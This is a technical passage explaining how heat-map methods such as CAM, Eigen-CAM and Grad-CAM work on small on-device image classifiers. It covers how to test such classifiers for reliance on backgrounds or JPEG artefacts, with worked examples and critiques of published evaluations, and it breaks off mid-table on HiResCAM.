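# Checking on-device vision models for reliance on backgrounds and image-compression noise

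## On-device vision models, shortcuts and heat maps

On-device vision models are neural networks that classify images on the same hardware that captures them. This hardware, called an edge device, can be a microcontroller with a few hundred kilobytes of memory, a phone or a small GPU board. Like larger networks, these models can score well in tests while relying on the wrong part of the picture or on traces left by the file format. Two broad ways to check for this are to compute a heat map, which is a grid of numbers giving each region's contribution to the model's score for a class, and to alter the image and see whether the score changes.

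Plant disease classification is a typical case. In *TinyCNN*, Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026) trained a network of 193,190 parameters to sort photographs of leaves into 38 classes, each a healthy crop or a crop with a particular disease. The network correctly classified 98.88% of held-out photographs from PlantVillage, the source of its training images, but 13.10% of 252 photographs from PlantDoc, whose images have natural backgrounds. They then computed heat maps for a few of the PlantDoc images. In every map they display, more than 80% of the total intensity lay outside the leaf, even when the network had correctly labelled the leaf healthy.

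This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. There are few maps, and Ho-Lam and Nguyen call the off-leaf figure a qualitative diagnostic because it depends on how well a separate procedure outlines the leaf. Field photographs also differ from PlantVillage in lighting and composition, so the fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the models relied on the background. However, PlantVillage backgrounds do contain information about the correct label. *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset* (Noyan, 2022) trained a simple classifier on only eight pixels from each image, four from the corners and four from the midpoints of the sides. Without any view of the disease, the classifier reached 49.0% accuracy, against 2.6% for guessing.

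### From pixels to logits

A photograph enters TinyCNN as three grids of 224 × 224 numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, here 3 × 3, across the grids. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, called a feature map. Each channel of the layer produces one feature map. High values in one map might mark edges, and in another a brown speckle. The first layer's window moves two pixels at a time, so the layer produces 64 maps of 112 × 112. Four more blocks follow, and the last produces 256 maps of 14 × 14. Each cell in these maps corresponds to a position in the photograph, but its value depends on a region 63 pixels wide, so a cell at the edge of the leaf mixes leaf and background.

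Small networks reduce computation by splitting the convolution into two steps. The first applies one 3 × 3 window to each channel, and the second mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution. In TinyCNN's last block, this takes 67,840 weights, where an ordinary convolution would take 589,824. MobileNet is the best-known family of networks built this way, and *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics* (2026) collects cases of it running on phones, drones and mobile robots.

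The next step, global average pooling, replaces each of the 256 maps with its average. A final linear layer turns the 256 averages into one raw score per class, the logit:

logit of class c = b(c) + Σₖ w(c,k) × average of map k

Here w(c,k) is the weight that connects map k to class c, and b(c) is a constant. The softmax function then converts the 38 logits into probabilities that sum to one. The pooling step discards location, so a strong response in a corner of the picture raises the average as much as the same response in the middle, wherever the leaf is.

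This computation from image to logits is the forward pass. A backward pass starts at a chosen logit and works back towards the image, computing gradients. These measure how fast the logit would change if an earlier number in the computation changed slightly.

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches that are each 16 pixels wide. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position and passes the lists through attention layers. Each layer replaces every list with a weighted mixture of all the lists, using weights computed from how well the lists match. At the end, the network either averages the lists or takes one extra list that it has carried through the layers for this purpose, and a linear layer turns the result into logits as before.

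Full transformers are large for small devices. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* by Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026) compares 13 waste classifiers and lists DeiT-S at 21.67 million parameters. Compact designs such as MobileViTv2, which has 4.40 million, combine convolution with attention. Attention makes it harder to trace a decision to a place in the image, because after a single layer the list of numbers for a patch on the object may already contain information from the background.

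### What the device stores

Some of these networks run inside the camera itself. TrailGuard AI, one of the systems that *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) compares, detects tigers and people on a processor in a field camera, and its notifications arrive about 30 seconds after the camera triggers. Such a device stores the program and the weights in flash, which keeps its contents without power. It holds the feature maps in SRAM, the fast working memory, while the processor computes them. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, plan for a microcontroller with 512 kB of SRAM and 2 MB of flash.

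Training normally produces weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers, four bytes each. Quantization stores them as low-precision integers and often treats the feature maps the same way. Each group of numbers gets a scale and a zero-point, and the device recovers an approximate value as

value ≈ scale × (integer − zero-point)

INT8 allows 256 integers and INT4 only 16. Suppose the weights in a layer span a range of 1.02. The INT8 values are then 0.004 apart, and a weight of 0.1234 rounds to 0.124. The INT4 values are 0.068 apart, and the same weight rounds to 0.136. INT8 would shrink TinyCNN's weights from about 773 kB to 193 kB.

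Engineers can quantize a model in two ways. In post-training quantization, they convert a finished model and use a small calibration set of images to estimate the ranges (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026, *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*). Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network learns. It usually keeps more of the accuracy but requires retraining the model.

Pruning removes weights rather than reducing their precision. An engineer can set individual weights to zero, which saves memory only if the storage format skips zeros. Removing whole channels shrinks the network on any hardware, but it also removes their feature maps, which are used to compute several kinds of heat map.

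### Shortcuts with a place and shortcuts without one

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Ordinary testing misses this because test images usually come from the same collection as the training images. The tag appears with the horses in both sets, so accuracy stays high until the model is used on images from another source.

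Classifiers trained on wildlife camera images are prone to relying on backgrounds, since a fixed camera photographs the same bushes thousands of times. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on some camera locations and tested it both there and at new ones. Its error rose from 19.06% at the training locations to 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped the images to the animal, the error rose from 8.14% to 19.56%. Cropping greatly reduced the error at both sets of locations, but it still more than doubled at new ones, so the scenery outside the crop cannot be the whole explanation. Newer networks still have this difficulty. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a later experiment in which accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones.

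Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports occlusion tests in which background regions still produced the label "basketball" with the ball covered, apparently because of the players and the court. The court is fair evidence for sorting sports photographs, but it is a shortcut for a robot that has to pick up balls.

Backgrounds, tags and flash reflections each occupy part of the image, so a tester can cover them or cut them out. This doesn't work for compression traces, because JPEG discards fine detail in every 8 × 8 block of pixels, which distorts both the object and the background. People seldom notice this distortion. It becomes a shortcut when, for instance, the pictures of one class came from a website that saves at low quality and the rest came straight from a camera.

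A heat map shows which locations affect the score, so it can't isolate a trace that is spread across the whole image. The map may highlight the object even when the score depends on JPEG distortion in the object's own pixels. Masking the background also fails, because the distortion in the object remains. Noyan showed this with blur, another property of the whole photograph. A classifier given only one blur value per image reached 11.7% accuracy on PlantVillage. Accuracy was low, but removing the backgrounds barely changed it, and the classifier still reached 10.0%, about four times the rate of guessing.

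Heat maps can't settle whether a model relies on traces of compression or resizing. Testing for that requires changing the traces while leaving the scene alone, usually by re-encoding the whole image. Jahan and colleagues used heat maps to check whether their waste classifiers relied on backgrounds. To check for reliance on image quality, they saved the test images again as strongly compressed JPEGs, or shrank and re-enlarged them. One class, the peel of the malta fruit, consisted entirely of small, low-resolution files, so a model that used file quality as a cue should have labelled degraded images of other things as malta peel. One of the two models made this mistake on no images and the other on four.

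### Measuring a heat map

Each heat map is computed for one image and one class. It often starts as a coarse grid (14 × 14 for a network shaped like TinyCNN), which software enlarges and lays over the photograph in colour. A class activation map (CAM), for example, is a sum of the last feature maps, weighted by the classifier's weights for that class.

A heat map is faithful to the extent that the regions it marks are the ones that change the model's score when altered. The deletion test removes regions one step at a time, from the map's highest-ranked to its lowest, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score drops sharply early on and the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the regions in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

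Take an image cut into five equal regions, with invented scores for the predicted class:

| Regions changed | Score during deletion | Score during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each step covers a fifth of the image, so the area under it is 0.2 times the average of the scores at its two ends. The first deletion step contributes 0.2 × (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.14. The five steps add up to 0.33 for deletion and 0.71 for insertion. A map that ranked the same regions in the opposite order would swap the two results.

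The areas under the curves depend on test settings that vary between laboratories. Dehghani and colleagues rank 196 patches, replace them with a blurred copy of the image in 20 steps and record the logit. Rabbi and colleagues take 50 steps, replace deleted regions with black, insert regions onto a blurred image and record the softmax probability. Results from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable. A half-deleted photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, which may explain part of the fall in score. Deleting regions in random order gives a baseline, and a map that does no better has not located anything the model relies on.

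Three other measures compare two maps with each other, for example before and after quantization. Pearson correlation asks whether the maps rise and fall together across their cells. For maps x and y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It runs from −1 to 1, and it ignores overall strength: doubling every value in one map leaves r unchanged.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the maps' means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ₁₂, usually within small windows whose results it averages:

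SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ( (μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d) )

The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, and unlike correlation, SSIM drops when one map is stronger than the other. Dehghani and colleagues use SSIM to measure stability by shifting an image a few pixels, adding faint noise and comparing the new map with the old one. They also warn that a map can score very well because it carries hardly any information and so hardly changes.

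Top-k overlap compares the highest-ranked cells in each map, often the top 20%. It divides the number of cells in both selections by the number in at least one. In a 14 × 14 grid, the top 20% is 39 cells. If two maps share 26 of them, the overlap is 26 / 52, or 0.5. Two random selections would score about 0.11, so a value near that means the maps agree no better than chance.

### Faithful, reliant, right

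None of these measures shows whether the model uses the object. In the table above, the region whose removal cut the score from 0.90 to 0.50 could be a cow or the pasture behind it, and the map would be equally faithful either way. Deletion and insertion test only whether the map is faithful to the model. Correct labels show whether the prediction is right, but TinyCNN's healthy leaves suggest that a right prediction can rest on the background. To learn whether a model uses the object, one has to remove the object or change its surroundings, and neither requires a heat map. For example, *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei, 2026) tested one network on leaves without backgrounds and on backgrounds without leaves.

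Heat maps that highlight the background are therefore a reason to investigate. Jahan and colleagues found such maps for the two models they trained from scratch, and wrote that the maps suggest partial reliance on background cues but do not prove it. Published work is often less careful when the maps highlight the expected region. *Robust Lightweight Deep Learning Models for Oral Cancer Screening* (2026) describes a phone-based system and lists sensor noise, flash reflections and background artefacts as cues that such a model might wrongly learn. Its heat maps closely matched a specialist's outline of the lesion, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the model avoids spurious background correlations. That inference assumes that the maps are faithful. Even faithful maps would not rule out reliance on sensor noise, because the noise covers the lesion as well.

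## Heat maps from a single forward pass

Classifying an image already does most of the computation needed for a heat map. The network's last feature maps are still in memory and keep a rough layout of the picture. In some networks, a weighted sum of these maps splits the logit exactly among the regions of the image, without a backward pass or a second run.

### Class activation maps

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the class activation map for networks that end, like TinyCNN, in global average pooling and one linear layer. Write Fₖ(i,j) for the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and N for the number of cells in a map. The logit is then

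logit of class c = b(c) + Σₖ w(c,k) × (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Fₖ(i,j)

Pooling and the linear layer only add and multiply by constants, so the sum over channels can come first:

CAM(i,j) = Σₖ w(c,k) Fₖ(i,j)

logit of class c = b(c) + (1/N) Σᵢⱼ CAM(i,j)

The logit is the bias plus the average of the map, so each cell contributes CAM(i,j)/N. Zhou and colleagues sum each feature map instead of averaging it, which only rescales the weights. They also set the bias to zero because the bias hardly affected accuracy.

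In an invented example, a network has two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells, one responding to leaf and the other to soil. The leaf fills the upper half of the photograph. The class "blight" has a weight of 0.2 for the leaf map, 1.5 for the soil map and a bias of 0.1. The class "healthy" has a weight of 0.6 for the leaf map, −0.4 for the soil map and no bias.

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Mean |
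|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf feature map | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Soil feature map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CAM for blight | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CAM for healthy | 3.0 | 1.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |

The logit for blight is 0.1 + 1.9 = 2.0 and the logit for healthy is 0.8, so the network predicts blight. The soil cells account for 6.0 of the blight map's total of 7.6, or 79%. Subtracting the healthy map from the blight map leaves a total of 3.2 in favour of healthy in the leaf cells and 7.6 in favour of blight in the soil cells, so the blight prediction depends on the soil.

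This subtraction is worth doing on real networks because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A region that raises every logit equally has no effect on the prediction, but it looks bright in every class's map. Many display tools also set negative cells to zero and stretch every map to the same range, so the displayed values no longer add up to the logit.

The breakdown is exact for cells of the last feature maps, but not for pixels. Each cell depends on a wider area of the photograph than the pixels beneath it, so covering those pixels may change the score by a different amount than the cell's contribution.

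### Layers after the pooling

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) restricts CAM to networks in which global average pooling and a fully connected layer follow the last convolution. Many networks need changes to meet this condition. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from several older networks and retrained the networks. VGGnet's error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% with two extra convolutional layers.

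MobileNetV3, a common choice for phones, doesn't meet the condition in its standard form. Its predecessor expanded the feature maps to more channels with a 1 × 1 convolution and then pooled them. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) moved this convolution after the pooling, so the network computes it once instead of at all 49 cells of a 7 × 7 grid. This change and the removal of some neighbouring layers saved 7 milliseconds, or 11% of the running time. *Mushroom image recognition and distance generation* (2022) describes the new order as pooling, convolution, a nonlinear activation and the output layer.

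The activation makes the derivation invalid. Suppose the activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and its input is the average of two cells with values 3 and −1. The average is 1, so the output is 1. Setting the first cell to zero makes the average −0.5 and the output 0, a fall of 1. Setting the second cell to zero instead makes the output 1.5, a rise of 0.5. The two effects add up to 0.5 rather than 1, and no fixed set of weights divides the output between the cells for every image. MobileNetV3 uses a smoother function than ReLU, but any nonlinear function causes the same problem.

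An engineer who wants exact maps from MobileNetV3 can replace the layers after pooling with a single linear layer and retrain it. Otherwise, the engineer has to use an approximation, such as Grad-CAM, which gets its channel weights from gradients.

### What a 7 × 7 grid can resolve

A 7 × 7 map of a 224-pixel image has 49 cells, each 32 pixels wide. A square object 96 pixels wide fills nine cells if it lines up with the grid. If it moves 16 pixels right and 16 down, it fills only four cells and partly covers another twelve. The map can't show which part of each partly covered cell mattered. Enlarging the map smooths its outlines but adds no detail.

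A finer grid seems to help. Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the strongest area of each map and compared it with a box drawn by a person. GoogLeNet failed on 60.09% of images with a 7 × 7 grid, and a version with a 14 × 14 grid failed on 56.40%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to resolution, but they also added a convolutional layer to the second version, which had a higher classification error (35.0% against 31.9%).

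### Maps that ignore the class

CAM needs the classifier's weights. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, proposed a map that doesn't use them and works with any convolutional network. Arrange the last feature maps as a matrix O, with one row per cell and one column per channel. In this notation, CAM is O multiplied by the weights of the class. Eigen-CAM computes the singular value decomposition

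O = UΣVᵀ

and multiplies O by v₁, the first column of V. Of all directions of length one, v₁ is the one for which the squared values of the resulting map have the largest total. The map therefore follows the strongest pattern in the features, and it is the same for every class.

In the leaf example, the squared values of the leaf feature map add up to 34 and those of the soil map to 10. The two maps don't overlap, so v₁ = (1, 0) and Eigen-CAM reproduces the leaf map, with 5 and 3 in the upper cells and zeros below. A tester would see a heat map entirely on the leaf, even though the soil features determined the prediction.

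This independence from the class can help with finding objects, because a wrong label doesn't change the map. With VGG-16, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report a localisation error of 47.67% for Eigen-CAM, against 57.20% for CAM. With ResNet-101, Eigen-CAM did worse than CAM, at 55.26% against 48.34%. The comparison is uneven because the figures for the earlier methods cover only correctly classified images.

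The same property is a serious defect when the map is used to check a decision. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin slightly changed the pixels of some images so that VGG-16 labeled them differently. The Grad-CAM maps changed with the label, while the Eigen-CAM maps stayed almost identical. They count this as robustness, but it also means that the decision can change without any sign of it in the map. *CAManim* (2023) found that Eigen-CAM marked the dog in a picture of a dog and a cat when the class in question was the cat. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

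*WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (Ellis, 2026) describes a classroom system in which a small, cheap camera board distinguishes cups, pens and empty scenes and sends a live 29 × 29 heat map to a browser. Each cell holds the largest value at that position across the last eight feature maps. Ellis reports that the heat map reduces speed by about 0.2 frames per second on a board that classifies 6.3 frames per second. Students are meant to watch whether the bright area follows the object or stays on the background, and Ellis treats a map centred on a cup as confirmation that the model learned the cup.

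That conclusion doesn't follow, because the maximum doesn't depend on the classifier's weights. A feature map can respond strongly to the cup and hardly affect the logit. The network has 20,595 parameters, exactly the number it would have if the last convolution fed a linear layer with a separate weight for every cell of every feature map. In that case the board could multiply each value by its weight for the predicted class and add up the eight products in each cell. This would break down the logit exactly, without any pooling, and the map would be no larger.

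### Reduced maps for a microcontroller

Dehghani and colleagues tested whether simplified versions of CAM would suit a microcontroller. They took a MobileNetV3-Small that had already learned from general photographs and trained it further on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven diagnostic classes. They then computed maps for 2,004 test images in 67 configurations, all from one forward pass per image:

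- plain CAM, and a method called Tiny-Saliency that uses the same feature maps (one configuration each)
- LR-CAM, which divides the side of the grid by a factor from 1 to 10 (10)
- Micro-CAM, which resizes the finished map to a chosen number of cells (10)
- Binary-CAM, which sets every cell to one or zero at a threshold (9)
- TopK-CAM, which keeps only the strongest cells (25)
- combinations of TopK-CAM and Binary-CAM (11)

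The 67 configurations are less varied than they look. LR-CAM rounds the side length of the grid down, so every factor of 4 or more leaves one cell. Micro-CAM can't exceed 7 × 7, whatever size the user requests. As a result, six of the configurations are plain CAM, and eight are maps of a single cell.

Dehghani and colleagues combine three measurements into a fidelity score: the deletion area, the insertion area and the average fall in the logit during deletion. They rescale each measurement across the 67 configurations so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the results. A fidelity of 0.94 means a map is near the top of this group, not that it is 94% faithful. The SSIM values measure stability under small shifts and noise.

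| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Fidelity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.9745 | 1.9960 | 0.9397 | 0.8205 |
| Micro-CAM, 6 × 6 | 1.1000 | 2.0021 | 0.7665 | 0.8663 |
| Micro-CAM, 4 × 4 | 1.2111 | 1.9926 | 0.6042 | 0.8780 |
| Micro-CAM, 1 × 1 | 1.3724 | 1.4381 | 0.0502 | 1.0000 |
| Binary-CAM, threshold 0.5 | 1.0201 | 1.8406 | 0.7840 | 0.8252 |
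| Binary-CAM, threshold 0.9 | 1.1506 | 1.6877 | 0.5100 | 0.9271 |
| TopK-CAM, top 46% | 0.9342 | 1.8683 | 0.9209 | 0.6566 |
| TopK-CAM, top 4% | 1.1803 | 1.6527 | 0.4477 | 0.9434 |

The fidelity score counts deletion twice, once through the deletion area and once through the average fall in the logit. The average fall is the starting logit minus the average logit during deletion, and the average logit during deletion nearly equals the deletion area. In every row of the table, the deletion area and the average fall add up to about 2.305. The double counting explains why the 6 × 6 map has much lower fidelity than plain CAM although its insertion area is slightly better.

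The one-cell map is perfectly stable because it is empty. Enlarged to the size of the image, a single cell gives the same value everywhere. Before comparing two maps, Dehghani and colleagues subtract each map's minimum, which turns this one into zeros for every image. All the means, variances and covariances in the SSIM formula are then zero, and what remains is

SSIM = (c × d) / (c × d) = 1

In the deletion test, all 196 patches have the same score, so their order depends on the sorting software and not on the image. The fidelity of 0.0502 is what one would expect from such an order. By contrast, TopK-CAM at 4% keeps at most two of the 49 cells and still reaches 0.4477, because those cells cover a part of the image that affects the model's prediction.

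The study included no random ordering, but the one-cell row can serve as a rough substitute. Compared with that row, plain CAM's deletion area is 0.40 lower and its insertion area is 0.56 higher, so CAM did find regions that affected the logit. An average over many random orders would be a better baseline, since one fixed order might begin in a corner that never contains a lesion.

Dehghani and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 mini, a language model, to choose among the best trade-offs for three kinds of user. Its selection included plain CAM every time. This adds little evidence, because the rules for clinical users already required the configuration with the highest fidelity.

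None of these maps were computed on a microcontroller. In the experiments' computing environment, a batch of 16 images took 43 to 45 milliseconds, nearly all of it for the forward pass and the basic CAM. Binary-CAM added about 0.01 milliseconds and the 5 × 5 Micro-CAM added 0.20, so shrinking the map increased the processing time.

The classifier was weak, with an accuracy of 66.77%. About two thirds of HAM10000 consists of ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would do about as well. The network probably did more than that, because its training gave rare classes extra weight. Dehghani and colleagues did not compare the maps with outlines of the lesions, so their results can't show whether the network relied on the lesion or on the skin around it.

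It is also uncertain whether the CAM in this study was exact, because Dehghani and colleagues describe the layers after the pooling only as a classification head. If they kept the standard MobileNetV3 layers, the map is an approximation.

### The memory budget

Of the 512 kB of SRAM on the planned device, a Cortex-M7 microcontroller, Dehghani and colleagues reserve 64 kB for the system, 64 kB for the program's stack and heap and 200 kB for the model, which leaves 184 kB for explanations. They estimate that CAM needs 27.5625 kB. This matches the size of the last feature maps at one byte per value:

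7 × 7 × 576 channels = 28,224 bytes = 27.5625 kB

The device has to hold these values anyway to pool them. CAM only requires keeping them a little longer, until the network has computed the logits and the program can select the class whose weights to use.

The estimate for Micro-CAM is 9.0 kB, which matches 4 × 4 × 576 bytes. However, Micro-CAM shrinks the finished map, so the device needs the full 7 × 7 feature maps first. Shrinking the finished map saves almost nothing because it has only 49 values.

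The assumed 200 kB for the model seems too low. At one byte per value, a 224 × 224 colour image takes 147 kB. The first layer of MobileNetV3 has 16 channels, according to *SAR ATR under Limited Training Data Via MobileNetV3* (2023), and produces maps of 112 × 112, which take another 196 kB. If the device holds the whole image while it computes this layer, it needs 343 kB. Adding the 128 kB for the system, stack and heap brings the total to 471 kB, which leaves 41 kB free instead of 184 kB.

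CAM might still fit in memory, because the device computes it at the end of the forward pass, when the memory for the image and the first layer is free again. Engineers can also lower peak memory use by overwriting values that the network no longer needs, one of the techniques that *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) surveys. Both possibilities need to be tested on the device.

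Measured memory use can be far higher than such assumptions. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) reports that a detector on a Cortex-M7 board used 759.2 KB of working memory, although its input took only 76.8 KB. A detector has extra output layers, so the comparison is not direct, but this one would not have fitted in 512 kB.

### A transformer that scores each patch

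Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, builds an exact breakdown into a vision transformer of about 0.25 million parameters. The network has two transformer blocks, no position codes and no extra list for the whole image. After the first block, a linear layer turns the list h₁(i) of each patch i into one score per class. After the second block, a small nonlinear network processes each patch separately to give r₂(i), and another linear layer produces a second set of scores:

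e₁(i) = W₁h₁(i) + b₁

e₂(i) = W₂r₂(i) + b₂

logit = 0.25 × mean of e₁(i) + 0.75 × mean of e₂(i)

In qZACH-ViT, all the nonlinear layers come before the averages, so the logit is exactly a mean of patch scores. MobileNetV3 made the opposite choice. qZACH-ViT builds on the older ZACH-ViT, which pools the patches and runs its nonlinear head once, but it runs the head for each of the 196 patches instead.

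To draw a heat map, Angelakis applies softmax across the patches in each set of scores:

A(i) = exp(e(i)) / Σⱼ exp(e(j))

The final map mixes the two results in the same proportions, 0.25 and 0.75. Its values are positive and add up to one, so unlike the raw scores, they don't add up to the logit.

Even the raw scores may mislead a tester, because attention mixes information between patches before the network scores them. Angelakis's own tests suggest that this mixing matters. He trained the network on seven small collections of medical images, with 50 images per class, and compared its built-in maps with those of other methods on 1,200 images. One test covers each patch in turn, records the change in score, and compares these changes with the heat map's values using rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

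| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Rank correlation with covering patches | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in patch scores | 0.339 | 0.364 | 0.108 | 9.9 |
| Attention rollout | 0.302 | 0.384 | 0.047 | 11.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.109 | 21.1 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.279 | 0.423 | 0.196 | 22.4 |
| RISE | 0.356 | 0.385 | 0.011 | 45.6 |
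| Covering each patch | 0.302 | 0.409 | 1 | 81.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.388 | 0.036 | 623.4 |
| Random map | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.001 | 0.4 |

Attention rollout follows the attention weights from layer to layer. The remaining methods use gradients or repeated runs, so most of them take much longer. The built-in map needs one forward pass and is the fastest apart from the random map. It beats the random map on deletion but does slightly worse on insertion, and with a rank correlation of 0.108, it predicts very little about the effect of covering a patch. Although the built-in map shows exactly how the network adds up its score, it evidently doesn't show faithfully which pixels matter.

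The classifiers behind these maps are also weak. With so few training images, macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) ranged from 0.27 for retinal scans to 0.73 for blood cells. The collections have no outlines of the relevant tissue, so Angelakis could not check whether the maps highlight it.

The built-in maps in the table come from a version trained with RASO, an additional method meant to keep the maps stable. At each training step, RASO computes one gradient for classification and another for agreement between heat maps. It scales the map gradient to the same length as the classification gradient. If the two gradients conflict, as they did in 45.9% of batches on average, it removes the part of the map gradient that opposes the classification gradient. Compared with adding the two objectives together, RASO made the maps more stable under noise and improved one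 of the faithfulness measures. The other seven of the ten measures did not differ significantly.

### Why cosine similarity flatters these maps

The obvious next check is whether the maps survive quantization. Angelakis compares maps partly by cosine similarity:

cosine = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √( Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ² )

Unlike Pearson correlation, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean. After softmax, every cell is positive, and if the patch scores are similar, every cell is close to 1/196. Two such maps share a large constant component, which raises their cosine similarity even when their patterns differ. For example, the maps (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) and (0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28) have a rank correlation of −1 but a cosine similarity of 0.98.

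Two unrelated maps with the same spread have an expected cosine similarity of about 1 / (1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the cells divided by their mean. With v = 0.2, this is about 0.96.

Angelakis found almost exactly this value, a cosine of 0.963, between the original maps for 28 images and maps computed after he replaced everything the network had learned with random numbers. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely in this test. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was −0.163, and the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109. Angelakis divides the number of shared patches by the size of one selection, so chance gives an overlap of about 0.10. Rank correlation and overlap depend only on the order of the patches, and by both measures the maps had practically nothing in common.

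The INT8 results are convincing because of the same two measures, rank correlation and top-10% overlap. Angelakis converted 210 trained networks and compared 3,600 pairs of maps from before and after conversion. The mean rank correlation was 0.9944 and the mean top-10% overlap was 0.9692. The mean cosine was 0.999955, which would be weak evidence by itself. The predicted label changed in 240 of 964,920 cases. The files shrank by 70%, and classification on one processor thread ran 1.41 times as fast, although part of the speedup may come from a change of software.

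However, these networks simulated INT8 rounding throughout training, and the "before" maps already include it. The figures show that the conversion closely reproduces the simulation, but not how much quantizing an ordinary floating-point model after training would change its maps.

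## Heat maps that need gradients or repeated runs

CAM works only on models where just averaging and one linear layer follow the last feature maps. Other methods avoid this restriction but need more computation. Some run a backward pass to find how strongly each cell or pixel affects the logit. Others use only the model's inputs and outputs, rerunning it on altered copies of the image, sometimes thousands of times for one heat map.

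### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced CAM's classifier weights with averages of gradients. The method takes an image and a class. After the forward pass, a backward pass computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every cell of the last feature maps. The average gradient over a map's N cells becomes the weight of that channel:

α(c,k) = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂(logit of class c) / ∂Fₖ(i,j)

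Grad-CAM(i,j) = ReLU( Σₖ α(c,k) Fₖ(i,j) )

The heat map is the same size as the feature maps. Computing it takes one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at those maps. The ReLU hides regions that count against the class, so Selvaraju and colleagues show them in a separate map by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. CAM's negative cells already show these regions, unless the software clips them.

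On a network like TinyCNN, the gradients are known in advance. The logit is the bias plus the sum of w(c,k) Fₖ(i,j) / N over all channels and cells, so

∂(logit of class c) / ∂Fₖ(i,j) = w(c,k) / N

This gradient is the same for every cell, so its average is also w(c,k)/N. Grad-CAM is therefore CAM divided by N, with negative cells set to zero. Rescaling the map for display cancels the division by N. A backward pass on such a network only recomputes weights the device already stores.

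MobileNetV3 has a nonlinear layer after the pooling, so its gradients depend on the image. But each cell affects the logit only through its channel's average, so all cells in a feature map share one gradient. Software can find this gradient by differentiating the few layers after the pooling, which handle one number per channel instead of a grid, though the resulting heat map is still an approximation.

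Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM and CAM heat maps with the effect of covering patches of 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was only 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, so neither map predicts well which patches will change the score when covered.

They also used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut. They had trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images per class, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added more images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set and retrained the network, and its test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. The retraining is better evidence than the maps, because the team changed the suspected cue and measured the result.

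### HiResCAM

Averaging the gradients loses information when cells of the same feature map affect the logit differently. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each cell by its own gradient:

HiResCAM(i,j) = Σₖ Fₖ(i,j) × ∂(logit of class c) / ∂Fₖ(i,j)

This method takes as much computation as Grad-CAM. Suppose a network has one feature map, which responds to brown areas, and a final layer with a separate weight for each cell. A brown spot on the leaf is in the upper left of the image, and bare soil is in the lower right.

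| | Upper left (leaf) | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right (soil) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
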